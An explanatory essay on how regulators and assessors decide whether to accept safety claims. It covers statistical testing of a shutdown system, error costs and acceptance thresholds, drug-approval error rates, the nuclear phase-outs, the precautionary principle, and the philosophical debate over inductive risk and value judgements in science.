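Auditors allow for base rates. Audit risk depends on the risk that the accounts were misstated before the audit and on detection risk, the risk that the audit will miss the misstatement. IFAC tells auditors to accept less detection risk, by seeking more persuasive evidence, when they think a misstatement is more likely. A regulator could do the same with shutdown systems. If 80% of submitted systems were bad instead of 20%, the regulator would need about 6,000 demands without a failure to keep wrong acceptances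 at two in every 1,000 submissions. That longer test would reject the ten-times-better system about 45% of the time, but a regulator who looked only at wrong acceptances, the equivalent of audit risk, would not notice these rejections.

### When the test differs from real use

All these error rates depend on the test demands resembling the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini required test cases to be statistically representative of what the software would meet in use. They said this was not always easy, but some companies had managed it and later confirmed their predictions in service. They also warned that nobody yet knew how to use test results from one setting to predict a program's reliability in another.

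For example, suppose that one in 200 real demands has the dangerous pressure pattern that the test rig never produces, and that the system always fails on those demands and on no others. It will pass a test of 4,603 demands, or of 4 million, and still fail on one in 200 demands at the plant. The chance of wrongly accepting this system is 100%, however long the test runs.

The tester must also recognise failures. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes much longer than running the program. If the checks on the shutdown system miss a random half of its failures, a system at the limit has a 10% chance, instead of 1%, of passing the no-failure test. The formula accounts for neither problem, so assessors have to judge separately how well the rig and the checks represent the plant.

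### Claims too strict to test

To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at 1%, a test needs about 4.6 divided by the claimed probability of failure in failure-free demands. A claim of one failure in a million demands needs about 4.6 million test demands. For the aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a tester would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years with one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a limit a thousand times stricter.

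Butler and Finelli of NASA make a similar calculation for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait for the first failure would be more than a million years if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 were. Even then, observing a single failure would leave large chances of both accepting a false safety claim and rejecting a true one.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of another billion. An observer with strong earlier evidence could expect more, but very little of that confidence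 would come from the test.

Systems that act rarely are an exception, because testers can produce demands much faster than they occur in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure at the one-in-a-billion level. They add that this figure is optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. The shutdown system's valves, for example, could not open and close ten times a second.

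Engineers sometimes try to avoid the problem by combining several less reliable systems whose failures they hope are independent. If they are, two shutdown systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together only once in a million, and a test of each system alone would be short enough to be practical. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers who work separately may make similar mistakes and some inputs are difficult for every program.

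Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the combined system for as long as they would run a single program. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and an engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

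According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for its highest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A safety claim may be true even if it is too strict to test. Littlewood and Strigini note that some products have proved extremely reliable once very many copies were in use, and they consider one failure in a billion hours a reasonable requirement for aircraft. A regulator who insisted on direct tests would accept no false claims of this kind, but would also reject every true one. The alternative is to rely on other evidence, such as the history of similar designs or mathematical proofs about the software, but its error rates are harder to calculate.

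### Errors that a monitor makes in operation

When nobody can test a system well enough, another option is to add a simpler system that watches it and takes over when it detects danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes one such monitor, the F-16 fighter's collision avoidance system. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and the aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

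Such a monitor can also make two kinds of error. A false alarm is taking control when there is no danger, and a missed detection is doing nothing when there is. Despite the name "run time assurance", these errors are part of system risk, because they can happen during any flight. Assurance risk arises when somebody decides whether to believe a claim about the monitor, for example that it misses at most one real danger in 1,000.

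The chemical plant's shutdown system is also a monitor. Some of its failures on demand are missed detections, and stopping a reaction that is under control is a false alarm. If engineers lower the temperature at which the system acts, it will miss fewer dangers but cause more unnecessary shutdowns. The test of 4,603 demands measures only its response to real danger, so a system that shut the plant down every minute would pass. A claim about false alarms needs a separate test during normal operation.

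## What each error costs and how sure one must be

A regulator who knows how often a test makes each error still has to decide how confident to be before accepting a claim, which depends on how much harm each error does. If accepting a false claim about the shutdown system could lead to an explosion, while rejecting a true one would only delay the plant by a month, the regulator should be very sure before accepting it. If the two errors are equally harmful, the claim only has to be more likely true than false.

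### The acceptance threshold

The acceptance threshold is the lowest confidence at which accepting a claim is better than rejecting it. Let p be the confidence that the claim is true, A the cost of a wrong acceptance and R the cost of a wrong rejection. Assume for now that right decisions cost nothing. Accepting then causes a loss only if the claim is false, and rejecting causes one only if the claim is true. Weighting each loss by its probability gives the expected loss from each choice:

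expected loss from accepting = (1 − p) × A

expected loss from rejecting = p × R

Accepting is better when (1 − p) × A is smaller than p × R, which happens when:

p > A / (A + R)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a wrong acceptance costs 100 units, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a wrong acceptance | Cost of a wrong rejection | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% |
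| 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the middle row, a regulator who is 90% sure of a claim should reject it, even though it is probably true.

The formula also shows when a regulator should act on a test's result. In the earlier example, where 80% of the submitted shutdown systems were good, a system that passed the no-failure test was about 99.6% likely to be good, and one that failed was still about 60% likely to be. Accepting the systems that pass and rejecting those that fail gives the lowest expected loss if a wrong acceptance is between about 1.5 and 250 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Below that range, the regulator should accept even the systems that fail, and above it, reject even those that pass. These limits would change with the share of good systems. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the general point that how strong the evidence must be depends on the base rate as well as on how bad each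 error is.

Right decisions usually cost something too. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) derives the same kind of threshold for a walker who sees the grass move and may be about to meet a snake. A detour costs the same whether or not there is a snake, so even a correct detour has a cost. The formula still works if A and R are the extra cost of each error over the right decision in the same situation.

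### What belongs in each cost

To find these extra costs for the chemical plant, suppose the new shutdown system fails once in 2,000 demands if the claim is true and once in 200 if it is false. The plant makes 20 demands over its life, and each failure causes an explosion that costs £500 million, including a sum for deaths and injuries. The expected cost of accidents is then £5 million if the claim is true and £50 million if it is false.

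The cost of rejecting the system depends on what the plant uses instead.

| After a rejection | Cost of rejecting | Extra cost of a wrong acceptance | Extra cost of a wrong rejection | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner spends £10 million on a proven system that fails once in 2,000 demands | £15 million | £35 million | £10 million | 78% |
| An old system that fails once in 250 demands stays in use | £40 million | £10 million | £35 million | 22% |
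| An old system that fails once in 100 demands stays in use | £100 million | None | £95 million | 0% |

In the last row, the regulator should allow the new system even if its claim is certainly false, because it would still fail only half as often as the old one.

A wrong acceptance can lead to deaths, injuries, evacuation and cleanup. If the manufacturer has sold many copies of a faulty design, there is also the cost of withdrawing all of them. A wrong rejection can leave equipment idle, force the manufacturer to repeat tests, and deprive people of whatever the system would have produced. It may also discourage manufacturers from developing safer systems.

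Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, calls for listing all such costs, including new dangers that a precaution creates. His example is the international phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The substitutes did little or no damage to ozone, but they added to global warming, and some were toxic to laboratory animals. The substitutes could also cost many times more than CFCs, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries.

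The two errors harm different people. An explosion harms workers and neighbours, while an idle plant mainly harms its owner and customers. People who would have benefited from a rejected system may never hear of it. If the public blames a regulator for every accident but never for a plant that stayed shut, the regulator may set a higher threshold than the total harm from both errors justifies.

### Whether the public's risk should come first

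Adding up costs treats a pound lost by the owner the same as a pound's worth of harm to a neighbour. The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected to this in her book *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She argued that when the probability of harm is uncertain, decision-makers should reduce the public's risk from wrong acceptance before the producer's risk from wrong rejection. In her view, protecting people from harm matters more than providing them with benefits. Producers also tend to receive most of the gains from a hazardous technology, while the public has less information and money to protect itself and often has not consented to the danger. She presumed that the public's risk should come first, but allowed that stronger reasons could outweigh this.

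The argument is most persuasive when a wrong rejection costs only profits. It is weaker when wrong rejections also harm the public, as when a regulator turns down an effective medicine. Both errors then cause harm, so the distinction between preventing harm and providing benefits does not determine which to avoid first. Avoiding wrong acceptances also cannot take absolute priority, because the only way to avoid all of them is to reject every claim.

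A regulator could set such a limit by giving extra weight to harm to the public. British safety law does something similar. It requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A measure that costs slightly more than its benefits are worth is therefore still compulsory.

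The law sets no exact ratio of costs to benefits. In evidence to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two for low risks and ten for high ones.

The rule is about adding safety measures, but the same weighting could apply to safety claims. If a wrong acceptance causes a loss of 100 and a wrong rejection a loss of 10, doubling the weight of the first loss raises the confidence needed to accept a claim from 91% to 95%, and multiplying it by ten raises the threshold to 99%. If a wrong rejection also leads to deaths, however, consistency requires giving those deaths the same extra weight, and the threshold may hardly change.

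### Error rates for new drugs

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used expected loss to calculate which error rates in drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would do the least harm for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. In a conventional drug trial, the designers limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. They then choose enough patients to have, usually, an 80% chance of approving an effective one.

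Montazerhodjat and Lo model a trial with two groups of equal size, one taking the new drug and the other a placebo or the existing treatment. Before the trial, the drug is equally likely to have a modest benefit of a fixed size or only side effects. A right decision after the trial does no harm. Approving an ineffective drug does a harm of 0.07 per patient, an estimate of the average harm from medical treatment on a scale where death is 1. The harm of rejecting an effective drug equals that of the disease itself, measured from its deaths and disability. The trial also does harm, because some patients take an ineffective drug and a longer trial delays an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the number of patients and the standard of approval together to minimise the expected total harm.

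The acceptance thresholds in this table are derived from how serious each error is. The error rates are the share of ineffective drugs that the trial would accept and the share of effective drugs that it would reject.

| Disease | Severity | Acceptance threshold | Best rate of wrong approval | Best rate of wrong rejection | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | About 9% | 27.9% | 1.2% | 1,027 |
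| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | About 12% | 16.6% | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | About 20% | 8.1% | 1.5% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | About 40% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | About 58% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2,414 |

The best rate of wrong approval was above the usual 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The published version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

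The study makes a good case against using one error rate for every disease, but its exact figures depend on the generous assumption that an effective drug is a cure, so rejecting it does as much harm as the whole burden of the disease. If a drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two errors would do about equal harm and the threshold would rise from 9% to 50%. The model also assumes that every drug has the same side effects, although a cancer drug may be far more toxic than average.

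The fixed error rate remains in newer guidance. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the FDA's guidance on trials that combine new results with earlier knowledge still begins with a design that controls the rate of wrong approvals.

### Deaths after nuclear plants closed

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months and Germany began to close its own permanently. Economists have since estimated how many people died because other energy sources replaced nuclear power.

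In Japan, power companies imported more fossil fuel and raised household electricity prices, by 38% in the Tokyo region. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, studied monthly data from 21 large cities. Prices rose at different times and by different amounts across the country, which helped them separate the effect of price from national trends. A 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3%, and by more in winter, and higher prices made very cold weather more deadly. Neidell and colleagues estimate that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would exceed 4,500 if people elsewhere responded the same way and had similar weather.

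*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that government campaigns to save electricity did further harm by raising mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate with the deaths from the accident, which they put at 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than these combined, so the claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident relies on the national extrapolation. The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because stopping the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Judging the shutdown requires an estimate of how many deaths it prevented from future accidents, which the study does not provide. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi concluded in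 an earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), that the decision caused "more harm than good", but the introduction to the published version omits this conclusion.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) examined the closure of ten of Germany's 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017 in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a computer model on hourly data to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports supplied most of the missing electricity. The working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution, and the Washington Examiner reported its estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published version (Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. WePlanet,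 which campaigns for nuclear power, gives a total of 24,000 premature deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026).

These estimates measure the cost of rejecting nuclear power. They do not show whether the reactors' safety claims were true, because coal smoke kills the same number of people either way. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. But Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, acknowledges that the benefits of closure (fewer accidents and less nuclear waste) are hard to quantify.

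A rough calculation shows how much the case for closure depends on confidence in the reactors' safety. Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion. Leaving waste aside, closures that cost €3 billion a year would be worthwhile only if the reactors would otherwise have such an accident at least once every 170 years or so. At €8 billion a year, the threshold would be about once every 60 years. If each of the ten reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, there would be one about every 1,000 years, and closing them would be a costly mistake.

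However, a 5% chance that the reactors were really 100 times more dangerous would raise the expected rate to about one accident in 170 years, enough to justify the lower cost. The operating record is evidence against a probability that high. All 17 reactors had run for at least 21 years without a major accident, and if they were that dangerous, the chance of such a record would have been only about 3%.

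The two countries also had different evidence. In Japan, the accident had shown that one plant was inadequately protected against tsunamis. That was a reason to stop similar plants until someone had checked them, even if most proved safe. Germany's decision followed mass protests and a sudden increase in perceived risk. Jarvis and colleagues say that no change in the economic or environmental conditions of German nuclear production caused the decision. Germany's closures are therefore more likely than Japan's to have wrongly rejected a true safety claim, though voters who objected to nuclear waste could support them without doubting that the reactors were safe. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

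### When to stop, permit or wait

Kaivanto's model covers cases like these, in which a regulator must act before scientists agree whether a technology is harmful. It uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unclear evidence. A study gives the technology a score. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the ranges overlap. Discriminability is the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. If it is zero, the study can't distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones.

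The regulator stops the technology if its score is above a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on discriminability and on the ratio of expected error costs:

ratio = (P(harmless) × extra cost of wrongly stopping) / (P(harmful) × extra cost of wrongly permitting)

These are the probabilities before the study. A low ratio favours stopping and leads to a low cut-off. If the ratio is low enough, almost any score would exceed the cut-off, so the regulator can stop the technology without waiting for the study. If it is high enough, almost no score would exceed the cut-off, so the regulator can permit the technology at once. For ratios in between, the study's result could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

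Kaivanto illustrates "almost any score" with a tolerance of 0.004, which means that the study would change the decision less than about 0.4% of the time. With that tolerance, his formulas give these ranges:

| Discriminability | Chance that a harmful technology scores above a harmless one | Stop at once if the ratio is below | Permit at once if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 1/4 | 4 |
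| 1 | 76% | 1/23 | 23 |
| 2 | 92% | 1/1,500 | 1,500 |

Better science widens the middle range, because a reliable study could overturn even a very one-sided starting position. If discriminability is zero, the middle range disappears and the slightest difference in expected costs determines the decision. Kaivanto suggests this can explain political polarisation, because people who don't trust scientists act as if discriminability were zero, so each group follows its own estimate of the costs.

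Stopping when the score exceeds the best cut-off is the same as rejecting when confidence in safety falls below the acceptance threshold. The basic model does not separately account for the effects of waiting, during which people may suffer harm or go without a benefit, so it is not enough on its own to determine when more research is worthwhile.

Kaivanto uses the model to reconcile two principles that their supporters often present as opposites. The precautionary principle has more than 20 definitions. Under a weak version, in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Under the innovation principle, which a group of European companies has promoted since 2013, regulators should fully assess how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak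 versions are compatible, because the precautionary principle guards against ignoring the harm from wrongly permitting a technology, and the innovation principle guards against ignoring the loss from wrongly stopping it.

Stronger versions do conflict. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Taken literally, this sets the acceptance threshold at 100%, higher than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. At the other extreme, the writer Adam Thierer would allow any innovation unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

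Neidell and colleagues criticise the precautionary principle for addressing the risk of acting but not the risk of the alternative. The criticism applies to Blackwelder's version. A supporter of the Rio version can reply that a measure that causes more deaths than it prevents is not cost-effective.

### Losses without limit and unknown probabilities

The formula works poorly when losses have no clear upper limit. If a wrong acceptance causes a million times the loss of a wrong rejection, the threshold is 99.9999%. If the loss from a wrong acceptance is infinite, the threshold is 100%. No evidence about a real system can reach that, so the regulator would reject every claim, including claims for systems that might prevent other disasters. If rejection could also lead to an infinite loss, the formula gives no answer.

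Some people treat certain losses as infinite. Kaivanto describes someone for whom no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. Such protected values conflict with a standard assumption of decision theory, that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is worth accepting for some benefit. Kaivanto keeps all losses finite to avoid the problem, but this does not address the concerns of people who hold these values. A regulator could instead rule out any option that violates a protected value and apply the formula to the rest. But nearly every option has some small chance of causing an extinction or a death, so the regulator would still have to decide which chances are small enough to ignore.

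Irreversible losses are easier to include. Kaivanto cites the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 studied the decision to build on wilderness. A government that waits can still build later, but it cannot restore the wilderness if it builds now and people then learn how valuable the land was. Losing the chance to decide with better information adds to the harm of wrong acceptance, which raises the threshold for accepting a claim. Wrong rejection can also cause irreversible loss, since a patient may die before a regulator reconsiders a drug.

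An assessor may be unable to give a single figure for confidence. Suppose that a wrong acceptance causes a loss of 100 and a wrong rejection a loss of 10, so the threshold for acceptance is 91%, and the assessor can say only that confidence lies between 85% and 99%. A cautious regulator would use the lowest figure and reject the claim. A regulator using minimax regret would instead work out how much worse each option could be than the other, and choose the one with the smaller maximum difference. At 85%, accepting has an expected loss of 15 and rejecting 8.5, so accepting is worse by 6.5. At 99%, accepting has an expected loss of 1 and rejecting 9.9, so rejecting is worse by 8.9. This regulator would therefore accept the claim, given the same evidence and the same losses.

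Supporters of precaution can reply that the most serious dangers may be ones nobody has thought of, which no range of probabilities covers. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) examines a version of this argument in which a regulator chooses between a well-understood option and one that depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar option.

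The paper treats everything unforeseen as one extra possibility. It gives that possibility a weight for how seriously to take it and sets limits on how much better or worse each option could turn out. Under minimax regret, the regulator should choose the familiar option if its largest weighted regret among the known possibilities is smaller than the other option's largest weighted regret from a surprise. The regulator doesn't need the probability of each unknown danger to use this rule, but still has to judge how bad a surprise could be and how much weight to give it.

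## Whether accepting a safety claim is a value judgement

A regulator who sets an acceptance threshold has to make a value judgement about how bad each error would be. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the experts who assess the evidence must make such judgements too. If the experts must, an assessor cannot report only the facts about a shutdown system and leave every value judgement to the regulator.

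### Rudner's argument

The American philosopher Richard Rudner made the best-known case that they must in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". Others had already pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their prejudices to the laboratory. Rudner found these arguments weak. An opponent could reply that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work begins, and that a good scientist tries to overcome prejudice. His own argument is about the central work of science:

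1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements in their role as scientists.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He thought it would be even more interesting to learn whether they had consciously considered the question.

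Rudner had several forerunners. Brown traces arguments against value-free science back to "The Will to Believe", an 1896 lecture in which the American philosopher William James distinguished the aim of believing truths from the aim of avoiding errors. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing, so everybody has to balance the two aims. C. West Churchman, whom Rudner credits, argued in 1948 that value judgements are part of statistical inference. Elliott (2011) explains that Churchman and Rudner let values affect only how much evidence scientists demand, and would not let scientists accept a hypothesis merely because it suits their ethical, political or religious values. On this view, a regulator could ask for less evidence about a new shutdown system if delay would keep a dangerous old one in use, but could not treat the evidence as stronger than it is merely because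 the owner wants to open the plant.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence. For a safety claim, this is the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

Safety standards already follow Rudner's principle that worse mistakes call for stronger evidence. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes the safety integrity levels in many standards, which set how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component based on the harm its failure could cause. In the aviation software standard DO-178C, for example, the highest level is for software whose failure would kill several people, and the lowest is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Engineers therefore have little reason to dispute the principle, but they can still ask who should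 apply it.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve a value judgement, but denied that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job. He argued that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability that the vaccine is safe might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. If the scientist accepts the batch as safe, the physician takes too great a risk, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet loses a vaccine worth using. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for every less dangerous use. If the scientist reports the probability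 instead, the physician and the vet can both use it.

Suppose a manufacturer sells the same shutdown system to two plants, and the assessor is 95% confident in the safety claim. At one plant, a wrong acceptance would be ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, so the acceptance threshold is 91% and the regulator should accept the claim. At the other, it would be 100 times as bad, so the threshold is 99% and the regulator should reject the claim. A report of 95% confidence is correct for both plants, but a report that said only "accepted" or "rejected" would mislead one of them.

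Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis is 95% probable is accepting another hypothesis, the one about its probability. The evidence does not prove that hypothesis either, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that it did not resemble ordinary science, in which physics textbooks list laws without giving their probabilities. He wrote that these difficulties might be fatal to his view but could not save Rudner's.

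In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen reports that the philosopher Heather Douglas thinks Jeffrey's reply leads to an endless series in which each probability needs a probability of its own. Henschen considers this unlikely. A gambler can offer odds of 19 to 1 without first accepting any theory about those odds, so a person can be 95% sure of something without accepting a further hypothesis. But an assessor who signs a report is also giving the regulator a figure to rely on, and people may die if it is badly wrong. Rudner's reply is therefore more convincing for published assessments than for private opinions.

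### Accepting a claim without acting on it

Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), first published in 1960, he argues that scientists can accept hypotheses without letting their own preferences affect the result.

Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, explains Levi's reasoning. Someone can accept a hypothesis without any practical objective, so accepting it differs from choosing to act on it. A scientist still needs a minimum probability for acceptance, but this may come from rules of inference that scientists have already committed to rather than from the scientist's values. Audi adds that a scientist might accept that a drug is not toxic and still want more tests before the public uses it. In an emergency, the same scientist might be willing to take the drug.

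Levi's distinction is most useful in research with no immediate application. Henschen's example is the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, where physicists had to decide what to believe. But an assessor usually examines a shutdown system because somebody wants to use it. Rules that the assessor adopted in advance may also contain somebody else's value judgement. If a standards committee demands more evidence where a failure could kill, it has already weighed the harm, even if the assessor only follows the rules.

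Believing every hypothesis that reaches a fixed probability also causes a problem, which Audi illustrates with a lottery. Suppose the minimum is 99.9% and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Someone who followed the rule would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. A regulator who is 99.9% confident in each of 1,000 shutdown systems does not have to hold contradictory beliefs, because the regulator can permit the use of all of them while expecting about one of the safety claims to be false. This is a reason to treat accepting a safety claim as permission to act, but it also means that the consequences of error matter.

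### Values in choosing and describing the evidence

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas argues that scientists can make harmful errors before they accept or reject a hypothesis, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals.

Some animals develop cancer without any dioxin, so the experimenters have to decide how large a difference between treated and untreated animals counts as an effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects.

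Pathologists then examine tissue from the animals' livers, and some samples are borderline. Henschen explains that classifying every borderline sample as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while classifying them all as cancerous may lead to regulation that is too strict. Finally, the scientists have to decide whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. If they wrongly assume such a dose exists, the public may get too little protection.

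Douglas gives two reasons why scientists cannot leave the consequences of such errors to the people who use their results. Scientists have authority, so others are likely to act on what they say. Decision-makers also never see many of the earlier choices, so they cannot weigh the risks themselves. She thinks the role of values is indirect. They help scientists decide which errors to guard against, but they cannot be evidence for a hypothesis.

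Henschen replies that the risks of error at the earlier stages add up to a total risk for the final hypothesis, and that the scientist can report this total. If the pathologist cannot say exactly how likely the errors are, the scientist can calculate the result twice, first classifying every borderline sample as cancerous and then classifying every one as harmless.

This could also work for the shutdown system. Suppose its valves must close within two seconds. In three of 4,603 test demands, their closing times were so near the limit that the timer could not show whether they were late, and in the rest they were clearly on time. An assessor who began by treating every probability of failure from 0 to 1 as equally likely would be about 99% confident in the claim that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 1,000 if the three unclear results were counted as passes, and about 68% confident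 if they were counted as failures.

With an acceptance threshold of 50%, the regulator should accept the claim either way. With a threshold of 91%, the decision depends on the three doubtful results, so an assessor who reported only one of the figures would in effect make the decision. Reporting both avoids this, but an assessor who did the same for every doubtful choice might end up with a range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. To say anything useful, the assessor has to exclude some possibilities as too unlikely, and how unlikely they must be depends partly on how much harm they could do.

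### Hedged claims

Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully. Unlike Jeffrey, he does not insist on probabilities. An assessor could write that the shutdown system passed 4,603 demands on a test rig, and that nobody knows whether the rig can produce every dangerous pressure pattern. This statement is so well supported that accepting it would be reasonable however high the stakes.

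Betz's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgements when they communicate results to policymakers. For example, if a form offers only "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, the assessor must round a borderline case up or down. Rounding up makes accepting a false claim more likely, and rounding down makes rejecting a true one more likely.

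An assessor can also hedge too much. A claim that the shutdown system's probability of failure is between 0 and 1 is certain to be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to open the plant. The assessor has to decide how much to hedge, which again means weighing the usefulness of the claim against the risk of error.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Jeffrey's solution depends on trustworthy probabilities. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating how much confidence an assurance case justifies. Five used networks of linked probabilities, six used theories that treat uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages. The methods' inventors had usually shown only that their method gave a plausible answer in one example. Graydon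 and Holloway looked for examples with implausible answers and found them for nine of the twelve methods.

In one example, an engineer argues that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated each hazard on a list. The argument works only if the list is complete. With 99.9% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.996% confidence that the system was safe. With only 0.01% confidence that the list was complete, it still gave 86.404%. Somebody almost certain that the list had omitted a hazard would therefore be nearly as confident in the system's safety as somebody almost certain that the list was complete.

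Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for approving critical systems. Their examples show that the methods sometimes fail, but not how often. They suggest controlled experiments or studies of past projects to find out.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give probability a smaller role. Assessors first make a yes-or-no judgement about whether an argument is sound, and calculate probabilities only if it is. Bloomfield and Rushby call the result a "useful but inexact augmentation", mainly for finding weak parts of an argument and for deciding how much evidence to collect for less critical systems.

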